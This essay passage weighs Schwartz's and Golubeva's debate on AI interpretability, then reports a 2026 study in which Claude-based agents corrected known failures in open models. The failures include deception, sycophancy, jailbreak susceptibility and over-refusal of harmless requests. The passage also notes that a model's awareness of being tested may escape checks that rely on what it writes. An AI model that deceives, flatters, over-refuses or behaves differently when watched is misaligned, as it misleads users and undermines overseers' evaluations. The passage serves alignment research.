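Two scientists had earlier disagreed about a more basic question, whether people should try to understand AI in human terms at all. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) argued that people should give up hope of doing so. His example was identifying top quarks, which are unstable particles, from the debris of their decay. Physicists traditionally look for signs they understand, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson, but neural networks trained on simulated data do significantly better. Researchers can extract a few simple measurements from a network, but the network always outperforms those measurements, and Schwartz regards this extra performance as the source of its power. He predicted that the gap between what people can interpret and what the machine can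 do would keep growing.

Anna Golubeva replied to Schwartz in *On interpretability in AI* (2022) that she "maximally" disagreed. She described a model that read X-rays well when they came from the laboratory that had supplied its training images but poorly when they came from another, because it relied on laboratory markers at the edges of the images. After its developers corrected this, its performance still varied with the scanner, the image resolution, and the patients' age and ethnicity. In her view, people who don't understand a model must either use it only where they already know the answers, which isn't enough for science, or take an unacceptable risk.

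Both arguments depend partly on the task. Schwartz's physicists train on simulations, so they know the right answers and can measure how often the network is wrong. A hospital that receives images from a new scanner may not have the right answers yet. Golubeva leaves out a third kind of task, where answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it.

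Schwartz's prediction that the gap will grow remains unsettled. In two Gemma models, larger SAE dictionaries did not reduce the nonlinear part of the error, so the part of a model that people can read does not automatically grow. But that experiment didn't compare successive generations of models. Golubeva's example is weaker evidence for reading internal features than it seems, because the developers discovered the markers through an ablation study, in which researchers remove something and see what changes. Researchers can do this to an image without interpreting the network.

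Some of her other claims are now out of date. She wrote that language models were far from being able to write a coherent scientific paper and that AI models were not agents pursuing goals. Schwartz had asked how long it would be before machines produced original research far better than that of human scientists. AI agents now do original research, including research on how to correct other models.

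### When AI makes the corrections

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. They couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

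For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score $s_0$ and a perfect score a method closed:

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap, so $c = 0.5$. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

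Most of the agents' methods did not touch the models' internals. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 56% mainly used ordinary fine-tuning on examples and 28% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. About 24% used activation steering, usually alongside other techniques. Steering mattered most for sycophancy, where the researchers also tested what happened when they restricted the agents' choices:

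| What the agents could use | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on existing public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any permitted data, including data they generated | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method, including steering | 26.4% |

The winning method steered a copy of the model away from a direction associated with sycophancy, then trained the model to match that copy. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the last improvement to steering, though the agents also gained other options at that stage and the researchers ran each condition only once. The agents had labels and a direction that changes the behaviour. The method needs such a direction, but it doesn't require anyone to know how the model produces sycophantic answers.

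Earlier research on models' internals still helped. For jailbreaks, the agents often edited a direction that Nanda and others had found to control whether a model refuses a request. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. The human researcher cited an experiment in which copying activations from a neutral prompt into a pressured one raised resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%, which suggested that the model still had the right answer available. This work on internals helped justify a correction that used only ordinary training.

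In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only its training data. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on the researchers' alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the measure covered only the same ten failures. Even so, this is strong evidence that AI can correct known failures in a leading model without using its internals.

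A "well-characterized" failure is one that existing benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The researchers also chose models that failed often enough to leave room for improvement, with scores below 0.9 on every safety benchmark. They would have excluded a model that failed once in 1,000 answers, because it would have scored 0.999. The study therefore leaves out failures that are rare, that nobody has thought to measure, or that appear only after days of work. It also doesn't show whether the corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

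Even the known side effects were hard to control. On five of the ten failures, the best method lowered the model's score for following instructions by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers' check missed these drops because it could reliably detect only losses larger than about 11 to 13 points. In a separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the method with the highest safety score closed far more of the gap than the eventual winner, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this and automatically rejected such methods.

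They also rejected methods that made the larger models more aware of being tested, but they judged this from what the models wrote. That check would miss any awareness that didn't appear in a model's writing, as seems to have happened with Opus 4.6 in several evaluations. An interpretability tool might detect it, even though the agents didn't need one to make their corrections. Chen and colleagues propose other ways to deal with failures that have no benchmark yet, such as predicting a new model's faults from those of earlier versions and turning a few examples of a new fault into a full test. Neither proposal requires reading the model's internals, but the second requires someone to notice the fault first.
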